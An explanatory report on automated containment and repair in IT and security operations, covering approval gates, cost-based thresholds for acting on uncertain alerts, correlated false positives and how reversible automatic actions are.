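# Automated containment and repair in IT and cybersecurity operations: limits, reversibility and self-inflicted outages

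## How an alert becomes an automatic action

Automated containment and repair is the use of software to stop an attack or a fault in a computer system, and sometimes to repair the system afterwards, without a person carrying out each step. Security teams use it to defend laptops, accounts and servers against intruders, and operations teams use it to keep services such as email, payments and websites running. Both receive more warnings than people can read, and both let software make some changes to the systems it monitors. This software can disconnect a machine in seconds, including a harmless one wrongly flagged as an intruder's.

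Containment stops an attack or fault from spreading, for example by isolating a computer, without removing its cause. Remediation removes the fault or the attacker's foothold and restores normal service. Two invented examples show how software comes to take either kind of action. In the first, a laptop seems to have ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment. In the second, an online shop's checkout service starts failing after an update.

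### A laptop that may have ransomware

The laptop runs endpoint detection software, which records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and reports this to a central server. One morning the software records that an unfamiliar program has rewritten several hundred documents in a minute.

An alert does not always indicate an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security rules. An alert about documents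 being rewritten could be caused by ransomware or by an encryption tool that the IT department had installed itself. In the second case, the alert would be a false positive, which is an alert or action directed at something harmless.

The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the raw records and links those that seem related, so SOC staff rarely read them directly. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects the team's tools and runs a playbook, also called a runbook, which is a written or programmed sequence of steps for a known kind of incident. For this alert, the playbook might look up the laptop's owner, search other machines for the same program and open a ticket. The ticket is part of IT service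 management, the system of requests, records and responsibilities that an IT department uses to handle work ranging from forgotten passwords to failed servers. The service management records may also show that someone had scheduled a new encryption tool for that morning.

Software can carry out much of the diagnosis. SecurityWeek reports that in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, every alert starts an automatic investigation of the machine's files, running programs and settings. The product classifies each item as malicious, suspicious or clean, and creates an action to contain or remove each malicious one. Another Microsoft feature, automatic attack disruption, works on the whole incident. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications, identifies the assets the attacker controls, and contains or disables them.

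If the laptop does have ransomware, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises organisations in its checklist *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* to isolate affected systems immediately, and to take the network offline at the switch if several seem affected. Switching a machine off is the fallback, because it destroys evidence in memory. Organisations then do the slower work of tracing the accounts involved in the breach, rebuilding machines from standard images, resetting passwords and restoring data from offline backups. Containment and remediation can overlap. Nelson and colleagues list disabling a breached account under eradication, their term for removing an incident's effects, while Microsoft's product disables accounts during an attack to stop the intruder from going further.

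### A service that fails after an update

The checkout service belongs to a different team, which does site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large software services running and responding to their failures. The *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE reserves "alert" for something that needs a person immediately. A problem that can wait a few days becomes a ticket, and everything else goes into a log that people read only when they have a reason. This usage is stricter than that of a security operations center (SOC), where an alert may only be a reason to look closer.

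Ten minutes after a shop releases a new version of its checkout program, one payment in twelve fails, and monitoring software pages the engineer on call. The update is the obvious suspect. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and Google Cloud describes new program releases as a common source of outages. This is why companies use change control, which sets rules for who may alter a live system, what tests and review must come first, and what record must be kept. The record gives the engineer a short list of what changed in the last hour. But an emergency fix is also a change to a live system, and it often gets fewer checks than the change that caused the trouble.

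The engineer can act before understanding the fault. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells staff in a major outage not to start by hunting for the root cause but to get the system working as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic from a broken cluster of servers. Here the natural step is a rollback, which returns a system to a recorded earlier state, in this case the previous version. Google's *Incident Response* counts an incident as resolved once the team has mitigated its impact, restored the earlier condition, or both, so the bug may remain after the incident is resolved. Google also recommends automating the process of releasing a change to a few users first, detecting problems quickly, and rolling back when they appear.

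### The usual actions

Most automatic responses draw on a short repertoire.

| Action | What it does | What can happen if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Cuts most of its network connections | Its user cannot work |
| Disable an account | Stops a person or program from signing in | An employee loses access, or a process that uses the account stops |
| Revoke sessions | Ends logins that are already open | Users lose their place and must sign in again |
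| Quarantine a file | Moves it to where it cannot run | A program that needs the file fails |
| Block an address | Refuses traffic to or from it | Customers or partners behind the address lose the service |
| Restart | Stops a program or machine and starts it again | Work in progress disappears, along with evidence in memory |
| Shift traffic | Sends requests to other servers | The other servers may overload |
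| Roll back a change | Brings back an earlier version or setting | Users lose a repair or feature that they needed |
| Delete and rebuild | Destroys a machine and creates a fresh one from a template | Anything stored only on the old machine is gone |

Some automatic actions are much easier to undo than others. They also differ in blast radius, the set of users and services that an action can harm if it is wrong. Designers can shrink the blast radius. For example, when Microsoft's attack disruption isolates a device, the isolation is time-limited and the device stays connected to the security services that staff need for investigation. The product can also "contain" a user, which blocks the account's activity on protected devices but leaves the account enabled.

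Automatic actions can also conflict with other automation. Microsoft warns that a script that regularly checks whether all current employees have working accounts may re-enable a disabled account while the attack continues.

### Who decides

In the most cautious arrangement, the system recommends an action and a person carries it out. Google, for example, mentions software that suggests mitigations to the on-call engineer. Even if the software has done the whole diagnosis, nothing changes until the engineer acts.

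Alternatively, the system prepares the action but waits for a person to approve it before carrying it out. The point at which it waits is called an approval gate. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* describes a "semi" setting for Defender that keeps actions pending approval whether the verdict is malicious or only suspicious.

The system can also act at once and let a person stop or reverse the action. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends the "full" setting, at which the product acts on items it classifies as malicious, lists what it did, and lets staff undo its actions. For cloud systems, CISA similarly suggests that software disable or delete any new firewall rule that admits all traffic and notify the rule's creator and the security team.

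Finally, the system may act with nobody expected to intervene, as when a program restarts itself after a crash. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising internet and cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically, such as large floods of traffic. The organisation's staff might then learn of the action only afterwards. Nelson and colleagues also recommend letting the organisation's own incident handlers select and perform containment by hand.

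Which arrangement an organisation has depends on its staffing as well as the product's settings. A stop button helps only if someone is watching and has time to press it, so a system that staff can stop during the day may in effect be fully automatic at night.

Approval gates can also become ineffective. Suppose a system proposes isolating 1,000 computers in a month, and 20 of those proposals are mistakes. Without a gate, 20 people lose the use of their computers unnecessarily. A reviewer who glances at the system's summary and clicks "approve" might catch two of the mistakes. The gate would then prevent a tenth of the wrongful isolations and delay 980 correct ones, which is little different from automatic action with a delay. A high approval rate is not enough to identify this problem, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 980 of the 1,000 proposals. A better measure is the share of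 mistaken proposals that the reviewer rejects, which is likely to be small when the reviewer sees only the evidence that the system selected. Google lists fatigue, familiarity and inattention among the normal problems of highly repetitive work, but this is not direct evidence of how well people review recommendations in practice.

The names of settings can also mislead managers about which actions need a person's approval. At Microsoft's "semi" level, attack disruption still contains devices without manual approval, although containment is among the most disruptive actions. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices.

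### From fixed rules to LLM agents

The oldest automation follows fixed rules. A monitoring program compares a number with a threshold, an antivirus program compares a file with a list of known malware, and a script performs the step that somebody wrote for that case. Google's early data centres ran on scripts such as "Autoreplacer" and "Babysitter", according to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues. Fixed rules are predictable, but they miss what their writers did not foresee. Statistical detection instead learns from past data what normal activity or past attacks look like. It typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the software acts. In IT operations this work is called AIOps, a name that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trace to the research firm Gartner in 2016. They find that the earlier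 models needed laborious data preparation, often lost accuracy after minor changes to the monitored system, and mostly just sorted incidents or recommended a solution.

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on vast amounts of text. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to choose and call tools, so it can change systems as well as describe them. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers research from 2020 to 2024, credit LLMs with reading free-text logs with little preparation, adapting to new systems often without retraining, writing scripts and invoking external tools. The last two abilities matter most for automatic action. A playbook's author fixes the steps in advance and colleagues can review them, whereas an agent can compose its steps during the incident. Older methods remain in use alongside newer ones. Microsoft says its attack disruption combines graph models, decision trees,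 neural networks and small language models.

### Delay and haste

Waiting can do harm in both of the invented cases. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint detection software, measured "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to another machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. An attentive analyst can respond within 29 minutes but is unlikely to do so within 27 seconds. Microsoft describes an attack in which intruders tried to encrypt devices remotely about half an hour after their activity began. Microsoft's software had already contained the account they were using, and the protected devices were not encrypted. The intruders tried again later that day with other accounts.

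Approval gates add to the delay. Microsoft reported in 2021 that customers at the "semi" level had remained at high risk because actions waited so long for consent. It also reported that full automation removed 40% more high-confidence malware samples than lower levels of automation did. This comparison was observational, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between customers, such as how much malware they had to remove. Microsoft nevertheless made full automation the default for new customers.

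For service faults, Google writes that "Humans add latency" and argues that a system that avoids emergencies requiring human intervention will be available more of the time, even if it fails more often. In March 2023, failing network devices caused a six-day outage that affected an estimated 70% of services to varying degrees. Walcer and colleagues conclude from it that when a clear signal identifies the failure, it is sometimes better to let software mitigate it before anyone looks for the cause.

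They also report that Google hastily tried load shedding, deliberately refusing some requests to relieve the servers, during a fifteen-minute global outage of YouTube in 2016. This set off a cascading failure, in which the breakdown of one part brings down others. They conclude that the riskiness of a fix should scale with the severity of the outage.

That rule is harder to apply to the laptop, because the SOC does not yet know how severe the problem is. If the unfamiliar program is a legitimate encryption tool, isolating one machine means one person loses a morning. If the IT department installed the tool on every laptop and the detection software reacts to each of them, the whole company loses the morning. These are correlated false positives, many wrong actions at once with one shared cause. A few more minutes of checking might show whether the program is legitimate, but if it is ransomware,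 it will keep encrypting files in the meantime.

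## Theory: when acting on an uncertain alert is worth the cost

Whether to isolate the laptop depends on how likely the program is to be ransomware, how much damage isolation would prevent, and how much harm a mistaken isolation would do. By about 2000, long before LLM agents, researchers were putting these quantities into formulas that apply to any software that acts on an alert.

### What a wrong response costs

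Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, argue that designers of intrusion detectors should aim for low total cost, not just statistical accuracy. They give each attack a damage cost (the harm it does if nobody responds) and a response cost, which includes staff time and downtime for repairs. They add a penalty for treating a legitimate event as an attack. When the software cuts off a legitimate user, they suggest setting the penalty equal to the damage cost of a denial-of-service attack, which would make the same resource unavailable. This seems right, since the user is locked out either way.

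Their scores are in points, not money. A denial-of-service attack has a base damage of 30, which they multiply by the importance of the target: 5 for a firewall, 4 for a mail or web server, 2 for a Unix workstation and 1 for a Windows workstation. The attack scores 30 × 5 = 150 on a firewall and 60 on a Unix workstation. A simple probe, in which someone quickly scans a network to learn what is on it, has a damage of 2 and a response cost of 5. Because the response cost is higher than the damage, the software only logs the probe.

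Lee and colleagues tested this rule on 1998 data from a simulated military network. They built six detection models and, for each, compared responding to every detected attack with responding only when the damage was at least as large as the response cost. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 points, while perfect detection with selective responses would have cost 24,046. Responding to every detected attack cost between 27,105 and 28,255 points, depending on the model. Responding selectively cost between 24,646 and 25,776, about 9% less. The most accurate model, with an error rate of 0.085%, did not have the lowest total cost, because a model with an error rate of 0.122% happened to catch higher-cost attacks. These totals depend on the mix of attacks in the data and on the optimistic assumption that a correct response prevents all of the damage.

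When the rule compares damage with response cost, it assumes that the detector is right. But the costs that Lee and colleagues list for each outcome are enough to calculate how likely an attack must be before the software should respond.

### The probability at which acting pays

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage that acting would prevent, *R* the cost of acting, and *F* the extra cost of acting wrongly.

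- Acting costs *R* in any case, and *F* as well if the alert is false, so its expected cost is *R* + (1 − *p*)*F*.
- Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pD*.

Acting is cheaper when *pD* > *R* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*R* + *F*) / (*D* + *F*)

The dollar amounts in the following table are illustrative. The second machine is a central login server, which all employees use to sign in to their other systems.

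| | Laptop | Central login server |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented, *D* | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of acting, *R* | 500 | 500 |
| Extra cost if wrong, *F* | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold | 2,500 / 162,000, about 1.5% | 1,000,500 / 1,800,000, about 56% |

On these figures, it is worth isolating a laptop even if 63 isolations are wrong for each one that is right. An attack on the login server would do five times as much damage as an attack on a laptop, but wrongly isolating the server stops the whole company from working, so it should stay connected unless an attack is more likely than not.

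If *D* is smaller than *R*, as with the probe, the threshold is above 100% and even certainty doesn't justify acting. Lee and colleagues' scoring multiplies both damage and response cost by the importance of the target. If the penalty equals denial-of-service damage, it grows in the same proportion, so the target's importance doesn't change the threshold. An attack that crashes a Windows workstation has a damage of 30, a response cost of 10 and a penalty of 30, which gives a threshold of 67%. On a firewall all three numbers are five times as large, and the threshold is still 67%. The scoring therefore can't represent a machine like the login server, where a wrong response is disproportionately harmful.

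The threshold also rises as an attack proceeds, because *D* counts only the damage that acting can still prevent. Once half the damage has happened, the laptop's threshold is about 3% and the server's about 71%, which is a reason to act early. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) proposed a system that compares the cost of a response with the damage of an unattended intrusion and deploys the most beneficial response preemptively. It also adapts its choices to the success or failure of earlier responses. But there is less evidence early in an attack, so *p* may still be low. A faster undo would help because it lowers *F*, and therefore the threshold.

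### Why most alarms can be false

The probability *p* that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers record 100,000 events a day, of which 2 belong to intrusions. If the detector catches both and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms and 2 real ones, so *p* is 2/102, or about 2%.

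Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more attacks, because the detector in this example already catches all of them. If it wrongly flags one event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. That share falls only to 58% if the detector catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them.

Axelsson thought that people would stop caring about an alarm that was real only 2% of the time. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that they would lose faith in an alarm system well before that point. For software, whether 2% is enough depends on the action. It is enough for isolating a laptop, where the threshold is 1.5%, but far too low for isolating the login server, where the threshold is 56%. The better detector, whose alarms are real 58% or 66% of the time, would just pass the server's threshold.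 Because one detector can be adequate for some automatic actions and inadequate for others, it makes little sense to tune the detector first and choose the responses afterwards. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, model a firm's joint decision about how to configure the detector, which determines how many alarms the firm has to investigate, and whether to investigate alarms or reject them outright.

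But the conclusion about laptops has a flaw. Axelsson's office has a few tens of workstations, so a hundred wrong isolations a day would cut each of them off several times daily, and nobody would get any work done. The formula still favors isolation because it counts every mistake at $2,000, the cost of one mistake in an office that is otherwise working. Adding up costs this way is valid only while mistakes are few and separate.

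### When mistakes come together

Suppose a company with 10,000 computers is choosing between two automatic systems. The first wrongly isolates ten computers every day. The second makes no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000, but wrongly isolates all 10,000 computers on the remaining day. Both average ten wrong isolations a day, so a buyer who compares only average accuracy will see no difference between them.

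With the first system, ten people a day lose some working time, and their colleagues can cover for them. If the help desk can reconnect 20 computers an hour, it finishes in half an hour. With the second, reconnecting everything at the same rate takes 500 hours, or about three weeks around the clock, and the help desk's own computers are among those isolated. Customers can't reach anyone, and colleagues can't cover for each other. A day like this, which real security products have caused, therefore does much more than 10,000 times the harm of one wrong isolation.

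Correlated false positives like these also distort the estimate of *p*. If one detection rule causes 10,000 laptops to report the same program within a minute, the reports all depend on whether that rule is right about the program, so they aren't 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. The software is in effect making one decision 10,000 times, and that decision needs its own *D* and *F*. A real outbreak across the company would do enormous damage, so the size of the batch isn't enough to show that waiting is better. But software that applies the laptop threshold to each machine separately would disconnect the whole company on a 2% chance that the rule is right, without anyone considering whether that is worthwhile.

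A rule's good track record offers limited protection. The natural way to estimate *p* is to calculate the share of a rule's past alerts that were real, but a new rule has no past alerts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. For automatic containment, the most useful finding would be whether the false positives share a cause.

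Some defences are designed to avoid shared causes of failure. *Intrusion Response Systems* (Foo, Glause and colleagues, 2008), a survey of the field before LLMs, describes systems that run several versions of the same service and let them vote on each result. An attacker who takes over fewer than half of the versions can't change the outcome, and the service continues without interruption. This depends on the versions having different weaknesses. The same applies to checks on an automatic response, because a second detector that uses the same list of malicious programs as the first will probably confirm the first one's mistakes.

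### Harm to other services

The login server had a high *F* because other systems depend on it. In practice, someone has to discover such dependencies before software can account for them. In the simplest response systems that Foo and colleagues describe, an expert fills in a table with one response for each expected alert. Like other fixed rules, such a table suits a stable system better than a changing one. Software following a table that was right in January may isolate a server that has since become essential.

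More dynamic systems analyse the attack in progress. They may estimate which services it has affected, choose a response by weighing the evidence against the response's severity, and check whether the response worked. Foo and colleagues found that not all of these systems did all three. They also suggest judging a response system by its effect on the organisation as well as its speed, for example by the value of the transactions an online shop fails to complete during an attack.

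*Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs* (Kheir, Debar and colleagues, 2009) represents a computer system as a graph of services that rely on one another, and uses it to calculate how harm to one service spreads to the rest. Such a graph would connect the login server to email, payroll and every other system that employees sign in to. According to Debar (2015), in *Towards a Quantitative Approach to Attack Response*, following the graph in one direction identifies a place where a response could stop the attack, and following it in the other shows the collateral damage.

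Kheir, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues (2010), in *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response*, applied the approach to the harm done by both attacks and responses. They wrote that existing methods did not cover every kind of impact, and that response systems had remained secondary "because no one trusts them" to change the configuration of running systems. A dependency graph could make people trust these systems more, but only if it is up to date. If a dependency is missing, the estimate of *F* will be too low and the software will act too readily.

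The same group of researchers developed an index, the return on response investment, for choosing between several responses. The original version took the harm that a response avoids, subtracted its operational cost, and divided the result by its collateral damage plus its operational cost. Debar lists problems with this, including that the absolute amounts are hard to estimate and that the index does not handle the option of doing nothing. For that option the formula divides zero by zero. The improved version is:

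(*ALE* × *RM* − *ARC*) / (*ARC* + *AIV*) × 100

*ALE* is the expected yearly loss without a response, *RM* is the share of that loss the response removes, *ARC* is the yearly cost of the response, and *AIV* is the yearly value of the infrastructure. The score for doing nothing is now zero.

Debar works through an example of account theft in a mobile payment service, with an expected loss of €1,200 a year and an infrastructure value of €2,600. Temporarily deactivating suspicious accounts removes 68% of the loss and costs €55, so its score is (816 − 55) / 2,655, or about 29%. Asking users for a second proof of identity removes 77% of the loss and costs €50, so it scores about 33%. This is the best single response in the example, and it lets legitimate customers keep using their accounts.

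The index is better suited to planning than to deciding about a particular alert, since it doesn't include the probability that the alert is false. Any harm to legitimate customers has to be counted in the yearly cost of the response, and a figure of €55 can include little of it. Another of Debar's examples, on two malware infections in the network of the engineering school Telecom SudParis, shows how much potential harm the index can leave out. He measures the reach of an attack or a response by combining the user accounts, network channels and resources that it touches. Blocking the internet domains that controlled the malware had the highest score of any single response, 125%, although 94% of its reach lay outside that of the attack. Most of this potential collateral damage might never occur, but an automatic system that ranked responses by the index alone would ignore it.

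### Waiting for more evidence

The threshold formula compares only acting now and never acting. Waiting a little is usually possible too, and is sometimes the best of the three options.

In Axelsson's example, 2 of a day's 102 alerts are real. Suppose each alert concerns a different laptop, in a company large enough that one mistaken isolation doesn't add to the cost of another. On the earlier figures, isolating all 102 laptops costs $251,000, and ignoring them all costs $320,000. Now suppose that within the next minute, half of the laptops with ransomware contact an unfamiliar server, while only one in a hundred of the others does. Software that waits a minute and isolates only the laptops that make this connection will, on average, isolate one infected laptop and one harmless one. Those two isolations cost $3,000, and the infected laptop it misses costs $160,000. Waiting is therefore the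 cheapest of the three policies if the damage to the other infected laptop during that minute costs less than $88,000.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time policies as an alternative to two bad extremes, acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, model an incident as a series of choices between waiting and acting. In their model, an attacker enters a network at a random time, and the defender sees only statistics from an intrusion detector and login attempts on the servers. After each observation, the defender updates a belief, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything observed so far. The defender then either waits or takes the next action from a fixed list. An early action might revoke user certificates, which recovers accounts that the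 attacker has taken over. The last action blocks all outside access, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off service to every client.

With *l* actions left and a current belief *b*, the defender should act when

E[*r*(act) + γ*V*ₗ₋₁(*b*′)] ≥ E[*r*(wait) + γ*V*ₗ(*b*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, which counts the benefit of keeping the service running and the loss from an intrusion. *V* is the best total reward the defender can expect from then on, *b*′ is the belief after the next observation, and γ is a factor that can give later rewards less weight. The left side has *l* − 1 because acting uses up one of the actions. Waiting keeps that action available and brings more evidence, but gives the attacker time.

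Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy is still to act when the probability exceeds a threshold, although the threshold now depends on how many actions remain. Calculating the thresholds exactly is infeasible for most practical networks, so they wrote a learning algorithm that adjusts them over many simulated incidents. The simulation uses measurements from an emulated network, in which real software runs on a virtual copy of an organisation's infrastructure. They also tested the learned policies on the emulated network.

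The attacker in this work follows a predefined sequence of steps and doesn't react to the defender. The follow-up, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), uses a different mathematical framework for attackers who do. It also points out that the same thresholds could determine when to alert a human operator instead of when to act automatically, so a system could alert an operator at a low threshold and act on its own at a higher one.

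In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) criticises earlier systems with guarantees of optimality because researchers had validated them only by mathematical analysis or in simulation. His own tests in emulated networks are a clear improvement, but they do not show how the policies would perform in a working company, where users do things that no one programmed into the emulation. A policy is also optimal only for the rewards its designer chose. If the designer underestimates the disruption caused by blocking the gateway, the algorithm will learn to block it too often.

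### Whether anyone can measure the costs

All of these models need numbers that organisations rarely have. Nobody knows in advance what a particular ransomware attack would cost, and stopping a service can cause harms, such as lost trust, that have no obvious price. In *A Framework for Cost Sensitive Assessment of Intrusion Response Selection*, Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues (2009) list measuring costs consistently as one of the challenges of the approach. In *The Methodology for Evaluating Response Cost for Intrusion Response Systems*, they assess a response by its operational cost, its suitability for the intrusion and its effect on the system. This gives organisations a common procedure, but someone still has to supply the estimates.

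Lee and colleagues accept much of the objection. They agree, citing earlier work on risk analysis, that trying to quantify every factor usually produces misleading results, and they recommend estimating relative magnitudes instead. An organisation would then need to know only that, for example, losing the firewall is five times as bad as losing a Windows workstation.

This reply works better in some cases than in others. Suppose the estimates of *D* and *F* in the earlier example could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The laptop's threshold is then between 0.5% and 5.4%. An alert with a 30% chance of being real justifies isolation anywhere in that range, so rough estimates are good enough. The login server's threshold is between 24% and 83%, so the same alert might or might not justify isolation. Relative magnitudes are enough to decide when one of *D* and *F* is far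 larger than the other. They help least when both are large and similar, which is when a mistake in either direction does the most harm.

The way Lee and colleagues suggest setting the scale is also somewhat circular. If an organisation believes that it should not respond to probes, and a probe has a damage of 2, they advise giving the response a higher cost, "say, 20". The organisation then derives the cost from the decision that the cost is meant to inform. This can still make its decisions consistent with one another, because the remaining scores follow from the first, but it can't show that the first decision was right.

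## Theory: what makes an action reversible

An undo can lower *F*, the extra loss from acting wrongly, and therefore the threshold for acting. How much it lowers them depends on what it restores.

### State and effects

Suppose a false alert causes security software to isolate a hospital server that holds test results. An administrator reconnects the server four hours later, with every file and setting unchanged. Doctors could not look up results during those four hours, so they may have repeated blood tests, postponed an operation or treated a patient without information they needed. Reconnecting the server does not undo any of this.

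Reversing an action can mean restoring the system's earlier state or cancelling the action's effects on people and other systems. Writing on automated response often uses "reversible" only in the first sense. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an automated response system for SOCs, classes ending a live session as reversible and wiping data as irreversible. The user of an ended session can sign in again but may have lost a half-written report. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, is more careful, pointing out that a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

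*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions under which cyber defence software may act alone, includes a scenario like the hospital's. An agent detects mass file renaming on a critical server, so it isolates the server, ends the server's sessions and freezes an account that the server's programs use. But the renaming is an approved migration. The agent's action passes the proposal's rollback check, although isolating the server has disrupted a service that customers use.

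Even in the narrow sense, reversibility depends on both the action and the circumstances. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, call a change irreversible if, at the time of recovery, an agent has no operation that restores the previous state using only the information it then has. By this definition, deleting a file is reversible if the machine has a current backup and irreversible if it doesn't, and changing a setting is irreversible if nobody recorded the old value. A consultant quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) recommends leaving critical steps to a fixed script, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that restores it.

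### Reversal time

The two kinds of reversibility correspond to two parts of the cost of a wrong action:

*F* = *c* × *T* + *L*

Here *c* is the cost per hour while the action's effects last. *T* is the reversal time, measured from the wrong action until its effects end, including the time to notice the mistake. *L* is the permanent loss, which undoing the action cannot recover.

The earlier laptop example put *F* at $2,000, which gives a threshold of about 1.5%. That $2,000 could be ten hours at $200 an hour, with no permanent loss. If the company cuts the reversal time to one hour, *F* falls to $200 and the threshold to 700 / 160,200, or about 0.4%. Isolating a laptop would then be worthwhile even if more than 200 isolations were wrong for each one that was right. An instant undo would lower the threshold only to 0.3%, because acting still costs $500.

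For the central login server, *F* was $1,000,000 and the threshold about 56%. If that loss builds up at $100,000 an hour for ten hours, cutting the reversal time to one hour lowers the threshold to about 11%. If half of the $1,000,000 is instead permanent, for example because customers leave and don't return, the same improvement lowers the threshold only to about 41%. An organisation that wants to automate an action with a large permanent loss gains little from faster reversal and needs better evidence before acting.

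An undo button may not shorten the reversal time by much. Suppose a laptop is isolated by mistake for ten hours, with eight hours passing before anyone notices the mistake, nearly two spent on checks, and ten minutes on reconnecting the machine. *SENTINEL-RL* attaches a reversal script to each incident ticket, so an analyst can run it with one click. In this example, that would save at most ten minutes.

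Reversal time also depends on how many mistakes happen at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 wrongly isolated computers, the help desk needs 500 hours to reconnect them all, so the average machine waits 250 hours. If about a quarter of those are working hours, the cost per laptop is about $12,500 instead of $2,000, and the threshold rises from 1.5% to 7.5%. These figures exclude the added harm of the whole company being offline at the same time.

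### Checkpoints, inverse operations, compensation and replay

A checkpoint is the recorded state that a rollback returns to. Rolling back requires no understanding of what went wrong, so it is useful against unfamiliar faults. But it also discards every good change made since the checkpoint and, as *Mnemosyne* (2026) notes, does not reverse effects outside the system.

An inverse operation cancels one action without undoing later work. For example, if software added three servers, it can remove three. Bindschaedler's design allows agents to use only seven repair actions, each with a declared method of recovery. Four have an inverse that software can apply mechanically, such as removing a limit on request rates. For two others, diverting traffic from a service and restoring an earlier configuration, the plan must include an explicit reversing step. A restart has neither, and if it fails, software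 can only try it again. The design excludes irreversible actions unless a human operator specifically authorises them.

A compensating action offsets effects that nobody can cancel exactly. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipients have already read the first message, and some may have acted on it. *Mnemosyne* treats compensation as a new entry in the record and keeps the original for audit.

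Someone has to choose the compensating action in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against asking an LLM to work it out after a failure, because a complicated history of retries makes a mistake more likely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of external effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still.

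Replay means carrying out recorded requests again after a rollback, to recover the good work that the rollback discarded. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, combined it with checkpoints and compensation in an email server. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter, which then deletes legitimate messages for several hours. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the old filter but lose today's mail. Their system instead works in three steps:

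1. Rewind: the system restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a time before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the filter, or changes anything else.
3. Replay: the system carries out the users' recorded requests again on the repaired server.

The rewind copies back the stored data without interpreting it, because software that tried to pick out the damaged parts might miss some. Replay can't copy data forward, because that would overwrite the repair. Instead, the system records what each user asked for, such as "deliver this message", and the repaired server processes the request again.

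Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, the corrected filter might remove a message that someone has already read. The system compares the new results with the old, ignores differences nobody could have noticed, and explains the rest in a message to the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading something that the replay may change, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide whether to delete the message.

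Failed mail delivery is harder to reverse because the sender is outside the system. Once the sender has received a final failure notice, Brown and Patterson's system does not deliver the message during replay, since the sender may have sent it again or contacted the recipient another way. The system therefore delays that notice, typically by four hours, and meanwhile notifies the sender that it will keep trying. If the operator finds the mistake during the delay, the only harm is that the message arrives late.

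In a test with 10,000 simulated users at peak load, rewinding took about ten minutes, and replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original requests had arrived. If an operator noticed a mistake after ten hours of such traffic, replay would take almost eight hours. Each hour of delay in noticing would add nearly two hours to the time between the mistake and its reversal. In the meantime, users can read their mail but can't change anything, and new messages wait. Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage, but left for later work the question of whether the tool helps real operators recover from mistakes.

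### Undo when someone else owns the machines

Brown and Patterson could copy back the server's entire storage. An organisation that rents computers from a cloud provider usually can't, because it can change them only through the provider's commands. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, observe that many administrators of such systems have no safeguard against their own mistakes. For example, deleting a virtual disk by mistake loses all the data on it.

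Reversing commands one by one may not undo an action. Weber and colleagues give the example of stopping a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Starting it again is the apparent inverse, but the machine may come back with a different network address. Other commands work only in a certain order, or fail unpredictably.

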